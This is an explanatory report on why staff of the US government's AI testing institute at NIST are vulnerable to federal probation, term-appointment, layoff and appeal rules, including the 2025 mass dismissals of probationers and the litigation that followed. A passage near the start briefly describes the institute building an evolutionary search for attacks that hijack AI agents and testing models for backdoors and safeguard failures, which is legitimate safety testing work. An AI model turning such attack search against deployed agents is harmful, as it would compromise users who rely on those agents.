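# Why new government AI safety units are vulnerable to civil service rules

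## What are these AI units, and what employment rules do their staff work under?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in late 2023, and Canada, Singapore and the European Union have since set up similar bodies. These institutes need staff who understand the newest models well enough to find out what they can do, and they have had to hire them quickly, in competition with the companies that build the models. Rules for public employees tend to protect the newest employees least, so one personnel decision can remove much of an institute's staff, even if nobody made that decision with AI in mind. The American case is the best documented, and the rules there changed considerably in 2025 and 2026.

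### The work and the people who can do it

The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's official page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks under the unit's third name in three years. Staff make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. They also assess models from rival countries, including for hidden backdoors, and help NIST write guidelines and voluntary standards. They cannot require companies to act on their findings.

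Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March show the daily work in more detail. To learn how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks for a user with other software), the staff built an imitation of Google's office suite from scratch and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also wrote a program that searches for attacks by an evolutionary method (roughly, varying the attacks and keeping the variants that work best). It measures how much effort an attacker would need to break a particular model, which lets the staff compare American and Chinese models on one scale. Under agreements, three leading AI companies gave evaluators privileged access to models before and after release, and waived their terms of service so that the evaluators could try to defeat the safeguards.

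Few people can do this, and AI companies want the same ones. Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, previously led work at OpenAI on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, described the unit as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But recruitment remains a worry. NIST ended its March presentation by asking its outside advisory committee, among other things, how to speed up the hiring of "talented AI researchers".

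The institute also has a small budget. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. Transformer put the 2026 figure nearer $15 million because it counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. With either budget, the unit is so small that a line of testing may depend on a handful of people.

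The Associated Press also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, but NIST has since listed some new documents under the CAISSI name. One is draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do without it.

### Three names and no statute

In November 2023, the same week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute through NIST at his direction. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, as its first chief technology officer (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Christiano and others joined later.

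The first renaming came on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor under President Trump, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A week later NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the Center would remain within NIST.

The second renaming followed from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Reuters was using the new name, CAISSI, by 12 October (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

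The institute's work changed less than its name did. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the institute in law, said at a January 2026 hearing that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He added that it would be unhealthy for each new administration to set up its own agency.

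Congress, however, has passed no law that creates the institute or lists its duties. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, an advocacy paper from before the first renaming, warned that the department could change the institute's scope or abolish it simply by deciding to. A cabinet secretary has since changed its name and emphasis by announcement, though the institute has not been abolished. Bills that would write it into statute were before the House in 2026.

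The institute's weak legal basis also makes its place in government easy to change. The Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but NIST describes it as one of its own units, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration asked the institute's officials in autumn 2026 to report informally to a White House office.

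Congress has not passed a statute giving the institute's evaluators fixed terms of office or limiting the grounds on which they can be dismissed. Those who are federal employees work for NIST, and their job security depends on the general federal rules for their type of appointment.

### Why federal employees have protection at all

For much of the nineteenth century, American presidents gave government jobs to their supporters, a practice known as the spoils system. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace it with a merit principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes this principle, under which agencies were to choose people for their qualifications after open competition. Protection against dismissal supports the same principle, since hiring on merit achieves little if the next administration can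 dismiss the people hired.

In the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, Congress abolished the Civil Service Commission and divided its work. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) writes and interprets the employment rules, and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears employees' appeals against their agencies. This separation gives employees more assurance of an impartial hearing, because OPM answers to the President and would otherwise be judging disputes about its own rules. In 2026 OPM took over part of the MSPB's caseload.

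The same Congress deliberately left new employees exposed to dismissal. A 1978 congressional report, quoted in OPM's (2025) guidance on the current rules, called it "inappropriate to restrict an agency's authority" to dismiss somebody who does not perform acceptably while on probation. The reasoning is sensible for a large, settled agency. A year of work shows more about a person than an interview does, and the agency needs an easy way to correct a hiring mistake before the full protections begin. Probationers are a small part of such an agency's workforce at any time, and Congress was not thinking of an office in which nearly everybody is new.

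### From appointment to layoff

Most federal civilian jobs fall into two classes. The competitive service is the larger, with about 1.2 million people in September 2024. Applicants for these posts go through a common process in which the government rates them against one another. The excepted service, about a third of the executive branch workforce, consists of posts that Congress, the President or OPM has taken out of that process. The Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment* (2026) gives the usual ground: an ordinary competitive examination would not be practicable for the post. One can see how that might apply to somebody whose job is to break the safeguards of a language model, for which no standard examination exists. (A third class, the Senior Executive Service, covers some 6,600 senior managers and has rules of its own.)

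The type of appointment matters as much as the class. A person who takes a continuing job in the competitive service starts as a "career-conditional" employee and becomes a full career employee after three years. Term appointments generally last more than one year and less than four, and agencies use them for temporary needs such as a special project or an extraordinary workload. Temporary appointments last up to a year. A new unit with an uncertain budget has reason to offer term appointments, which end on a known date unless the agency extends them.

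New employees serve a probationary period, called a trial period in most posts outside the permanent competitive service. In the competitive service it lasts one year. Most people in the excepted service need two years to gain full rights, though veterans with hiring preference and some members of veterans' families need only one. Until employees gain full rights, the agency can dismiss them without proving a case against them.

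Since an April 2025 executive order, an agency that wants to keep an employee must also certify in writing that doing so would advance the public interest. Without this certification, the job ends when the probationary or trial period does. If the agency failed to certify because of an administrative error, its head has 30 days to petition OPM to reinstate the employee, according to supplementary guidance (OPM, 2025).

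New staff have little recourse if they are dismissed. OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* sets out the rule for dismissals from 2 September 2026. Four groups of employees may appeal to OPM, which replaces the MSPB for these appeals. They may argue that the agency acted for partisan political reasons or because of their marital status, or that it skipped required steps when it dismissed them over something from before their appointment. They may not argue that the agency misjudged their work. Most excepted-service employees in a trial period are in none of the four groups and cannot use this route. Complaints of discrimination on grounds such as race or sex go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

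Once the period is over, an agency that wants to remove an employee must give at least 30 days' written notice, allow time for an answer with supporting evidence, and be ready to defend its decision before the MSPB. In a misconduct case, the agency must prove to the MSPB that the conduct more likely than not took place, that it bears on the efficiency of the service, and that dismissal is a reasonable penalty. The employee can also win by showing that the agency made a harmful error in its own procedure.

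These rights do not cover posts that the government classes as policy-making or policy-advocating. That exception used to apply mostly to political appointees. It now also applies to career staff in a new class called Schedule Policy/Career, into which Trump moved about 8,000 positions in June 2026.

Even employees with full protection can lose their posts in a reduction in force (RIF), the federal layoff procedure. An agency can carry out a RIF when it reorganises or runs out of work or money, and it need not show that anybody did anything wrong. It compares employees within a defined part of the agency, the competitive area, to decide who stays. Length of service has traditionally counted in the employee's favour, along with type of appointment, veteran status and performance. Employees can appeal against separation, demotion or a furlough of more than 30 days under a RIF. Under rules that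 OPM (2026) described in August, these appeals too move from the MSPB to OPM, for notices that agencies issue after the change takes effect.

Nearly every protection in this sequence grows with time in post, which hardly anybody in a new unit has. The US institute had been announced fewer than fifteen months before the administration changed on 20 January 2025. Nobody whom NIST had hired for it from outside government could have completed a two-year trial period, and anybody who had joined the competitive service from outside within the previous twelve months was still on probation. Staff who came from older parts of NIST, as Tabassi did, could bring years of service with them, but the outside specialists whose skills the government had set up the institute to use could not. An established laboratory that hires five people a year has five probationers, while an institute that hires its whole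 staff in one year has only probationers. A rule written for the laboratory therefore removes far more people from the institute.

Staff leave a unit of this kind in four main ways:

- dismissal during the probationary or trial period, which is quick and needs little justification;
- expiry of a term appointment, for which the agency has only to do nothing;
- layoff through a RIF, which can reach people with full protection;
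- resignation, which no employment rule prevents, and which comes more easily to people whom AI companies are also trying to hire.

An agency can also remove a fully protected employee for misconduct or poor work, but it has to make and defend each case separately, so a whole unit is unlikely to empty this way. The four ways also affect one another. An evaluator who sees colleagues dismissed during probation, or whose own term will end in a few months, has good reason to take an outside offer before then, and the personnel records will list that departure as a resignation.

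## How are AI evaluators hired, and what job security does each route give?

An agency hiring an AI evaluator chooses both a selection method and a type of job. The selection method mostly affects how quickly the agency can hire. The type of job (permanent, fixed-term, or non-federal) determines most of the person's rights if the agency later tries to remove them. An agency can therefore use a fast selection method to fill a permanent job. In its 2026 advertisements, the US institute used fast methods but mostly offered temporary jobs.

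### The routes in

Permanent posts in the competitive service are the most secure but the slowest to fill. The agency normally has to advertise the job, rate and rank the applicants, and apply veterans' preference before a manager may choose. The average federal hire took about a hundred days in the years before 2025. According to a 2012 NIST list of appointment types, a permanent employee has standing in any layoff from the start and gains the full protections against dismissal after probation.

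Under direct hire, an agency does not rate or rank applicants or apply veterans' preference, and the manager can pick anyone who meets the minimum qualifications. The agency must still publish the vacancy and give priority to well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs elsewhere. Agencies may use direct hire where candidates are scarce, and NIST also has its own standing authority. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012), a Federal Register notice, made that authority permanent for nuclear reactor operators, among others. A direct-hire job does not have to be temporary. When NIST's Software and Systems Division used direct hire to recruit an AI technical expert, NIST mentioned a probationary period but no end date.

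A term appointment is also in the competitive service, and an agency can fill it by direct hire or ordinary competition. Unlike a permanent appointment, it has an end date. Until then, a term employee who has completed the trial period has much the same protection against dismissal as a permanent employee.

NIST has used excepted-service appointments mainly for people who do not fit ordinary competitive hiring, such as students, academics, outside experts and non-citizens. Faculty members get appointments of one year at a time. Experts and consultants can work only intermittently or temporarily, and NIST normally pays them no more than the daily equivalent of the top salary on the General Schedule (the standard federal pay scale), excluding the local supplement. Postdoctoral researchers come for up to two years through a National Research Council programme, in which one of the institute's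 teams takes part. The institute cannot use the route for non-citizens because it employs only US citizens.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a university, a state or local government, a federally funded laboratory or certain non-profit organisations lend an employee to a federal agency. The two employers sign an agreement that describes the work and divides the cost. The secondment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. Either side can end it early, and the employee then returns to their old job. This may be the safest way for a tenured professor to work as an evaluator, because the university provides the job security. An engineer at an AI company cannot use this route, because the Act does not cover businesses.

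Guest researchers work alongside federal staff but are not federal employees. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to register their interest in guest researcher arrangements, collaborations with non-profits and federal jobs. Another NIST group, which studies how people use technology, has since advertised for an associate researcher for 2027. NIST offered part-time work at $38.46 an hour for one year, with options to renew, and specified that associates are not federal employees. At full-time hours, that rate would come to about $80,000 a year, roughly two thirds of the lowest salary for a senior evaluator at the institute.

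Contractors work for a company that the agency pays. Once a contract is in place, the company can supply a specialist within days or weeks, at a salary it chooses. But the agency can end the contract for its own convenience, and any claims the specialist has are then mainly against the company. Agencies also may not give contractors decisions that only officials can make, so a unit made up entirely of contractors could run tests but not decide what the government should conclude from them.

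| Route | Speed | Pay | Maximum length | Claims if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent competitive post | Slow under the ordinary competition | NIST pay bands, up to $197,200 in 2026 | None | Few during probation; then notice, a chance to answer and an appeal |
| Direct hire | Faster, with no rating or ranking | Same as for the post | Depends on the post offered | Depends on the post offered |
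| Term appointment | Depends on how the agency selects | Same bands | Four years for the institute's posts | Few during the trial period; then as for a permanent post until the end date; none against expiry |
| Excepted-service appointment | Often fast, with no ordinary competition | Varies; a daily cap for experts | One year, renewable, for faculty; two years for postdoctoral researchers | Few, usually for the first two years |
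| Secondment under the 1970 Act | As fast as two institutions can agree | Usually the home salary, with the cost shared | Two years, extendable to four | Return to the home employer |
| Guest researcher | By agreement | From the home employer, a grant or an hourly rate | Often one year, renewable | No civil service rights |
| Contractor | Fast once a contract exists | Set by the company | The contract, generally up to five years with options | Mainly against the company |

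### What the institute offered in 2026

On 3 February 2026 the institute opened applications for a technical job on its Frontier Assessment team, which evaluates American and foreign models and tracks how their abilities are changing. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed a three-week application window and a salary range of $121,785 to $197,200. The top figure is the ceiling on General Schedule salaries, so the institute could not have offered a particularly good candidate more under the ordinary pay rules.

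According to the full terms on the federal recruitment site, NIST used direct hire, citing a severe shortage of candidates. It placed the post outside the bargaining unit, so no union negotiates for the evaluator or can take a dismissal to arbitration. NIST could impose a one-year trial period. If it did, the job would end after that year unless the evaluator received the written certification that agencies have had to give since 2025. NIST could also extend the appointment "up to four years without further competition".

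Other teams recruited on the same conditions, including the four-year limit. NIST sought a research scientist to study AI systems in real workplaces, a specialist to evaluate biological AI models, a member of the cyber team, and a social scientist to manage the institute's partnerships with the leading AI companies. The social scientist needed experience of negotiating formal agreements. If that person's term lapses, the institute loses its main contact for getting access to models before release.

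These advertisements give the four-year limit but not the length of the first term. The best evidence for that comes from other parts of NIST. *Synthetic Biology Scientist*, a NIST advertisement from May 2026, has the same extension clause and offers a two-year appointment, extendable to four years. A physicist's post the month before also had an initial term of two years (NIST, 2026). The first term for the institute's evaluators is therefore most likely two years too, though a manager could have set a different length.

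Under those terms, the job ends after the first year unless somebody certifies the evaluator, and after the second unless somebody extends the appointment. An evaluator can therefore lose the job without anyone deciding to dismiss them.

The institute did advertise at least one job that looks permanent. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, from May 2026, mentions a probationary period, the term used for permanent competitive posts, and has no four-year limit. The job paid the same as the Frontier Assessment one. But applicants needed a current top-secret clearance with access to intelligence material, which few people outside government and its contractors hold, so an AI researcher from a company or university would rarely have qualified.

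Existing federal employees had another small advantage. USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, listed a research post on the institute's Applied Systems team. If the person selected received the post as a temporary promotion, it could last five years or become permanent without a new competition. Only someone already in a federal job can be promoted, so the clause could not help outsiders. The post was open from 4 to 29 December 2025, with a salary of $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*.

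Direct-hire applicants still faced some of the usual formalities. NIST classed most of these evaluators as information technology specialists, so candidates had to show "customer service" as one of four basic competencies. A doctorate could not count towards the qualifications. Reviewers read only the first two pages of a résumé, even for the research scientist job, for which NIST wanted a record of peer-reviewed publications. These rules don't affect job security directly, but they add to the work of replacing an evaluator who leaves.

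### NIST's own personnel system

NIST has run its own version of the federal pay and employment rules for decades. It began as an experiment, which NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (1997) made permanent under a 1996 law. The system also covers the institute's staff.

The system groups occupations into career paths and replaces the fifteen grades of the General Schedule with a few broad pay bands. NIST ties raises and bonuses to annual performance reviews instead of mainly to length of service. Scientists and engineers are in the ZP path, and the institute recruited most of its evaluators in bands IV and V. Band IV required a year of experience equivalent to General Schedule grade 12, and band V a year equivalent to grade 14. Because a band spans several grades, a manager can offer a strong candidate a higher starting salary, or raise it later, without arranging a promotion.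 NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), another of the February vacancies, had a salary range starting at $85,447, so the institute could also recruit people with less experience.

These advantages help with recruitment, but the system gives NIST's scientists less job security than other federal employees have, because probation in the scientific and engineering path can last up to three years instead of the usual one. The Department of Commerce lists this group separately in its order on probationary periods. There is a case for the longer period, since a research project may take more than a year to show whether the person running it is any good. But it also makes a permanent post less secure at first than it looks. Depending on the length NIST sets, a permanent evaluator could still be on probation when a colleague hired on a two-year term has finished the trial period and gained fuller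 rights, though the colleague has those rights only until the term ends.

Not every NIST term post has a one-year trial. The physicist hired in 2026 was on trial for the whole initial two-year term, and so had no protected time during it. But that physicist could receive extensions up to six years and move into a permanent post without a new competition. The institute's advertisements contain no such conversion clause, so as they stand, an evaluator who wanted to stay beyond four years would have to compete again for a different appointment.

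### How a term appointment ends

Federal regulations treat the end date of a term appointment as a condition the employee accepted at the start, so letting the term expire is not legally a dismissal. The agency need not give a reason or let the employee respond, and the employee cannot appeal to the MSPB as a dismissed colleague could. The agency also avoids the layoff procedure, which might require it to offer the employee another job, and it ordinarily owes no severance pay. The employee can still file a discrimination complaint, but would have to show that unlawful discrimination was behind the decision not to extend the appointment.

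An agency that wants to remove a term employee after the trial period but before the end date has to use the dismissal or layoff rules. The Department of Commerce's layoff handbook (2025) covers term employees in the competitive service as well as permanent ones. Waiting for the term to end is usually easier. An official who would hesitate to dismiss a capable evaluator may find it easy not to sign an extension, particularly if the budget is uncertain or a new agency head has not yet set priorities.

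Term employees do not gain competitive status, which lets permanent staff apply for jobs open only to current and former career employees. An evaluator whose term has expired therefore applies for another federal job as an outsider, however good their work was.

Longer terms would postpone the problem. In September 2020, OPM proposed letting agencies appoint scientific and technical staff for terms of up to ten years. Nearly six years later, NIST was still offering the institute's evaluators terms of at most four years.

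### Twenty people hired in one year

Suppose an institute hires 20 evaluators during 2026, all on two-year terms that it can extend to four years, and nobody resigns. During 2027 their one-year trials end, and the agency must certify all 20. During 2028 their first terms run out, and it must approve 20 extensions. During 2030 they all reach the four-year limit. Even if the agency values every one of them, it must then advertise new posts, and the evaluators must apply for their own jobs or leave.

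In each of those years, the whole staff is at risk at once. A budget delay in 2028, or a department head who halts personnel decisions for a few months, could end many of the jobs without affecting the rest of the agency. The agency would then lose what those evaluators had learned about testing a particular company's models, along with the informal contacts through which much of that testing happens.

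Suppose instead that the institute hires five people a year from 2026 to 2029. It takes four years to reach full size, but from 2030 only five people reach the limit each year, and the other fifteen can train their successors. A long-established laboratory ends up with staggered dates without planning them. A new institute cannot easily stagger its hiring, because the government set it up to produce results at once. Its founders could give some of the first 20 hires permanent posts or terms of different lengths, but they would have to plan for departures in 2030 while still recruiting in 2026.

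The example leaves out resignations, which would spread the departures out a little. It also assumes that the institute is allowed to replace the people it loses, which was not true in 2025.

### When nobody may refill the post

On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze hiring for federal civilian jobs. No agency could fill a post that was vacant at noon that day, or create a new one, unless an exemption applied. The exemptions covered immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and OPM could grant others. Agencies were also barred from using contractors to get round the freeze.

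The institute was recruiting when the hiring freeze began on 20 January. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025) invited applications from 16 to 22 January, a very short window by federal standards, for a term post managing tests of AI models' safeguards. The freeze covered the vacancy unless NIST could bring it within an exemption. On the same day, Trump revoked the Biden order on AI, which the new manager was supposed to help AI systems comply with.

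Trump extended the freeze in April and again in July, and it lasted almost nine months. An agency can normally fill a vacancy within a few months of an evaluator's resignation, but posts left empty by resignations or expired terms during the freeze stayed empty until the freeze ended. Agencies could still move existing staff to where they needed them most. That helps a large agency with many similar jobs, but NIST could not readily retrain a chemist or a building-materials engineer to test language models by attacking them.

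A February 2025 order added a longer-lasting limit. Agencies were to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with exemptions for areas such as law enforcement. If the rule were applied evenly, the institute in the example could hire five replacements for 20 expired terms. But the ratio applied to whole agencies, so an agency head who cared about AI testing could give the institute more than its share of hires and other units less. When the freeze ended on 15 October 2025, another order required agencies to plan their staffing each year and to have a committee of senior officials approve new hires, including replacements for departing evaluators.

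These controls did not stop the institute from recruiting. It advertised the Applied Systems research post seven weeks after the October order, and more vacancies followed in February and May 2026. By autumn, however, recruitment had stopped. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, from agent security to partnerships, and marks each "not hiring at this time". It gives no reason, and the pause may only be the end of a recruitment round. If the February recruits started in mid-2026 on two-year terms, their initial terms would end in mid-2028, and NIST will need to extend them or be hiring again by then.

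## How easily can a new employee be dismissed?

Until mid-2027, NIST can probably dismiss an evaluator who joined the US institute in mid-2026 with little formality. New employees were about as easy to dismiss before 2025, but the agency then had to give a reason, and employees kept their jobs if it did not dismiss them.

### Until April 2025: a written reason and a narrow appeal

Under the old regulations, an agency had to dismiss a probationer who failed to show that they were fully qualified to stay. The dismissal letter had to state at least the agency's conclusions about what was wrong with the person's work or conduct, according to the text quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The agency did not have to prove those conclusions.

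Probationers could appeal to the MSPB only over dismissal for partisan political reasons, dismissal because of marital status, or improper procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OPM v. AFGE and Related Litigation* (2025). This limited appeal dated from 1963. According to OPM, its predecessor, the Civil Service Commission, had given probationers broader rights in 1958 but withdrew them four years later.

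The requirement to give a written reason protected probationary employees only indirectly, by making a manager give a specific claim about the employee, which the employee could then show to be false. If the agency did nothing before the probationary period ended, the employee stayed and gained full protection by default.

### Since April 2025: out unless certified

President Trump reversed that default on 24 April 2025 with Executive Order 14284, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service*. The order replaced the old probation regulations with a new Civil Service Rule XI, which also covers trial periods in the excepted service. The certification requirement took effect 90 days later, on 23 July 2025.

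Under the order, officials chosen by the agency head should, if practicable, meet the employee at least 60 days before the period ends to discuss the person's work and the agency's needs. One of these officials or the agency head must issue the certification within the final 30 days. Without it, the job ends on the last working day of the period. If the employee's anniversary falls on a Monday, for instance, the job ends by the close of the Friday shift.

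Certification counts only if it is made within those 30 days, so an agency cannot protect a promising recruit early. It also cannot certify a whole year's recruits together unless they all started at about the same time.

A new employee must show why the government should keep him or her. The agency may consider performance and conduct, but also its own needs and whether keeping the person would advance its goals or the government's. An evaluator could therefore do excellent work and still lose the job because a new department head wanted less AI testing. The evaluator's supervisor gives an opinion on the work, but agency heads are to choose officials who can also judge how well keeping the person fits the government's goals.

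Under a regulation that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued in June 2025, a new employee's dismissal letter now has to give only the date the job ends, according to Fedweek, a news site for federal employees. OPM stressed that agencies no longer had to cite a problem with performance or conduct. It also drafted a form on which recruits acknowledge the conditions for keeping their jobs.

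Under Rule XI, previous federal service shortens the period only if it was in the same agency and the same line of work, with no more than one break of up to 30 days. An AI specialist who left the Department of Energy for a new appointment at NIST could therefore have to start the period again.

The order left OPM to decide who could appeal, but OPM's rule took effect sixteen months later and does not cover earlier dismissals. Based on the two texts, an employee dismissed in between could use neither the old appeal nor the new one, unless another law gave them a way to challenge the dismissal.

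### Since September 2026: appeals to OPM

OPM hears appeals against dismissals on or after 2 September 2026, on much the same narrow grounds as the MSPB did. An employee can also appeal against an agency's failure to certify, but only on grounds of partisan politics or marital status.

The employee has 30 days from the dismissal to file. The agency then has 30 days to respond and the employee 15 to reply, and OPM aims to issue a first decision within 60 days of the reply. An evaluator who files on the last day would get an answer about four and a half months after the dismissal, and may well be working for an AI company by then. The decision becomes final after another 30 days unless one side asks OPM to reconsider it or the OPM director reopens it.

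An employee who wins can get the job back, with back pay, interest and reasonable lawyers' fees, but no compensation for other losses. Winning is difficult because the employee must show that the claim is more likely true than not, without a right to a hearing or to discovery (the process by which one side obtains the other's documents). The agency must hand over the records it relied on, but these are unlikely to show a political motive because the agency put them together itself. OPM can investigate further or hold a hearing if the records do not settle a question of fact.

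The Code of Federal Regulations' *Right to appeal* (2026) also bars courts from reviewing OPM's decision. Previously, the losing side at the MSPB could appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a specialised court in Washington.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, defended the change by saying that the MSPB's backlog kept employees and agencies waiting for months and sometimes years. According to OPM, the MSPB settled only 55.8% of its cases within 120 days in the 2025 fiscal year. But Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026) attributed the backlog to a shortage of board members. The 2025 shortage began when Trump dismissed one of them. Raymond Limon, who sat on the board until February 2025, called the new process "a paper exercise" and argued that it went against Congress's 1978 decision to keep appeals out of the personnel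 office.

OPM replies that its own regulations, not a statute, gave the MSPB these appeals. That argument is fairly strong for probationary employees, since Congress gave them very little protection in 1978. The practical objection to the rule seems stronger. The rule bars officials who took part in a dismissal from handling the appeal, but the OPM director can reopen any decision before it becomes final, and the President can replace the director. In 2025, a federal court also found that OPM itself had directed a mass dismissal of probationary employees.

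The institute's evaluators may not be able to use this appeal. According to OPM's web page for employees, *Probation/Trial Period Appeals*, people in the competitive service with less than a year of continuous service can appeal. The regulation is narrower because it refers to the part of Rule XI on career and career-conditional appointments. In 2026 the institute mostly advertised term appointments, which are neither. Read literally, the regulation would leave evaluators on term appointments with no appeal to OPM.

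NIST's permanent scientists have a different problem, because their probation can last three years. Employees with a year of continuous service cannot appeal to OPM, on the ground that they may have the ordinary rights against dismissal. In the second and third years, a scientist's protection therefore depends on whether those rights apply during probation.

Unions including the American Federation of Government Employees sued OPM in August 2026 over two other new rules, on employees' suitability and on performance ratings. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they do not ask the court to strike down the probation appeal.

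### The mass dismissals of February 2025

The old regulations were still in force when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day Charles Ezell, OPM's acting director, told agencies to send OPM a list of all their probationers by 24 January and to decide promptly whether to keep them. According to an April ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), his memo noted that agencies could dismiss these employees without giving them the right to appeal to the MSPB.

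According to the court's September order, which draws on OPM's emails, OPM told agencies on 12 February to finish the dismissals by the end of the next day. On 14 February it extended the deadline to 17 February and described the people to dismiss as those whom agencies had not identified as "mission-critical". OPM supplied a template letter with blanks for the name and job title. The letter gave everyone the same reason, that their performance had not shown that keeping them would be in the public interest. OPM insisted that the letters identify a problem with performance or conduct, but told agencies that the problem did not have to appear in any earlier appraisal. In less than a month, agencies dismissed 25,406 probationers.

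Some agencies obtained exemptions. The National Transportation Safety Board had 20 probationers among its 435 staff. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told OPM in January that the agency had decided to keep all of them. In February she wrote again to say that 13 were working on an aircraft collision in Washington, four on a crash in Philadelphia and two on a bridge collapse in Baltimore. An OPM adviser then agreed to exempt them. The Department of Justice also went through OPM's exemption process and kept all 10,468 of its probationers.

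Neither agency cited any individual's performance in its request. Protection depended on whether somebody with enough authority could persuade OPM that the work mattered. An accident investigator could point to a wreck in the river, but the case for an AI evaluator would have been harder to make because the work prevents or detects harms that mostly have not happened yet. A request to protect the institute's staff would also probably have had to go through both NIST and the Commerce Department.

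### What the courts decided

The first to sue were mostly organisations rather than the dismissed employees. Non-profit organisations, unions and the state of Washington challenged OPM in California on 19 February 2025. In March Judge William Alsup ordered six departments to reinstate their probationers, as many as 16,000 people, according to the ABA Journal's *Nonprofits that challenged mass firings didn't have standing, Supreme Court says*. His order was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

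The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 8 April with an unsigned *Order in Pending Case* (2025). The injunction depended on the claims of nine non-profit organisations, which had argued that the dismissals would disrupt public services their members used. The Court decided that this was not enough to give them standing, the legal right to sue. It did not consider whether the dismissals were lawful. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson dissented.

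Alsup had at first doubted that he could hear the unions' claims, because Congress had set up the MSPB and a separate labour authority to deal with such disputes. After further argument he changed his mind, and on 18 April he issued a second injunction on the unions' behalf.

In his final ruling in September 2025, Alsup found that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their staff, and that the reason it had supplied was false. The government argued that OPM had only offered guidance, since agencies such as the Department of Justice had chosen to keep their probationary employees. Alsup answered that those agencies had needed OPM's permission to do so. He also found that one of the government's lawyers had fabricated a quotation on this point by joining part of an email to words that appeared nowhere in the exchange.

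But the judge did not order the agencies to take anyone back, because he expected the Supreme Court to overrule such an order. Also, by then many of the employees had found other work and many of their posts had disappeared. Instead he told the agencies to correct personnel files and write to each person saying that they had not been dismissed for their performance. He barred OPM from ordering dismissals at other agencies, with a limited exception. Agencies could still dismiss people if they made the decision themselves and did not use the template.

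In August 2026 the government asked the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, arguing that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

In a second case, in Maryland, nineteen states and the District of Columbia argued instead that the mass dismissals were really a layoff, for which agencies must give states 60 days' notice. The district court agreed and ordered eighteen agencies to reinstate people. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit suspended that order on 9 April 2025, and in September it ruled by two votes to one that the states had no standing either. Judge Harvie Wilkinson acknowledged the human cost but wrote that the employees "are nowhere to be found in this case", as CBS News reported in *Appeals court rejects states' challenge to mass firings of probationary workers*.

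Employees who tried to bring their own cases faced other obstacles. Some asked the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates unlawful personnel practices, to look into their dismissals. The MSPB temporarily halted some of the dismissals to allow the office to investigate. After a change of leadership, the office's interim head reportedly said that it could not review the mass dismissals because they more likely reflected the new administration's priorities than decisions about individuals. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the dismissal letters, which cited each person's performance as the reason.

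Other employees went to the MSPB as groups. They could not easily use the narrow appeal for probationers, so their lawyers also argued that the agencies had carried out layoffs, for which employees have wider rights. An MSPB judge rejected this argument in the case against the Department of Homeland Security. She reasoned that because the department had not followed the layoff rules, the MSPB could not hear claims that it had broken them. Employees of the Department of the Interior also lost. Both groups, about 2,000 people according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *DHS Probationary Employees 1 Class v. Department of Homeland Security*, have appealed to the Federal Circuit.

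The employees' lawyers argue in Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Petitioners* (2026) that the MSPB's power depends on what an agency did, not on what it called the action. Under the judge's ruling, oddly, an agency that ignored the layoff rules entirely would escape a review that it would face for making one mistake in applying them. But the judge concluded that the departments had not targeted positions, as a layoff must. The employees filed their opening brief in July 2026, and the court will probably hear the case in 2027.

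By late summer 2026, no appeals court had decided whether the dismissals were lawful. Most of the employees got their jobs back at some point, but agencies dismissed thousands of them a second time, according to two workers' lawyers in Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services alone dismissed at least 1,600 people again in May 2025. Others returned to work but were not paid for the weeks they had missed.

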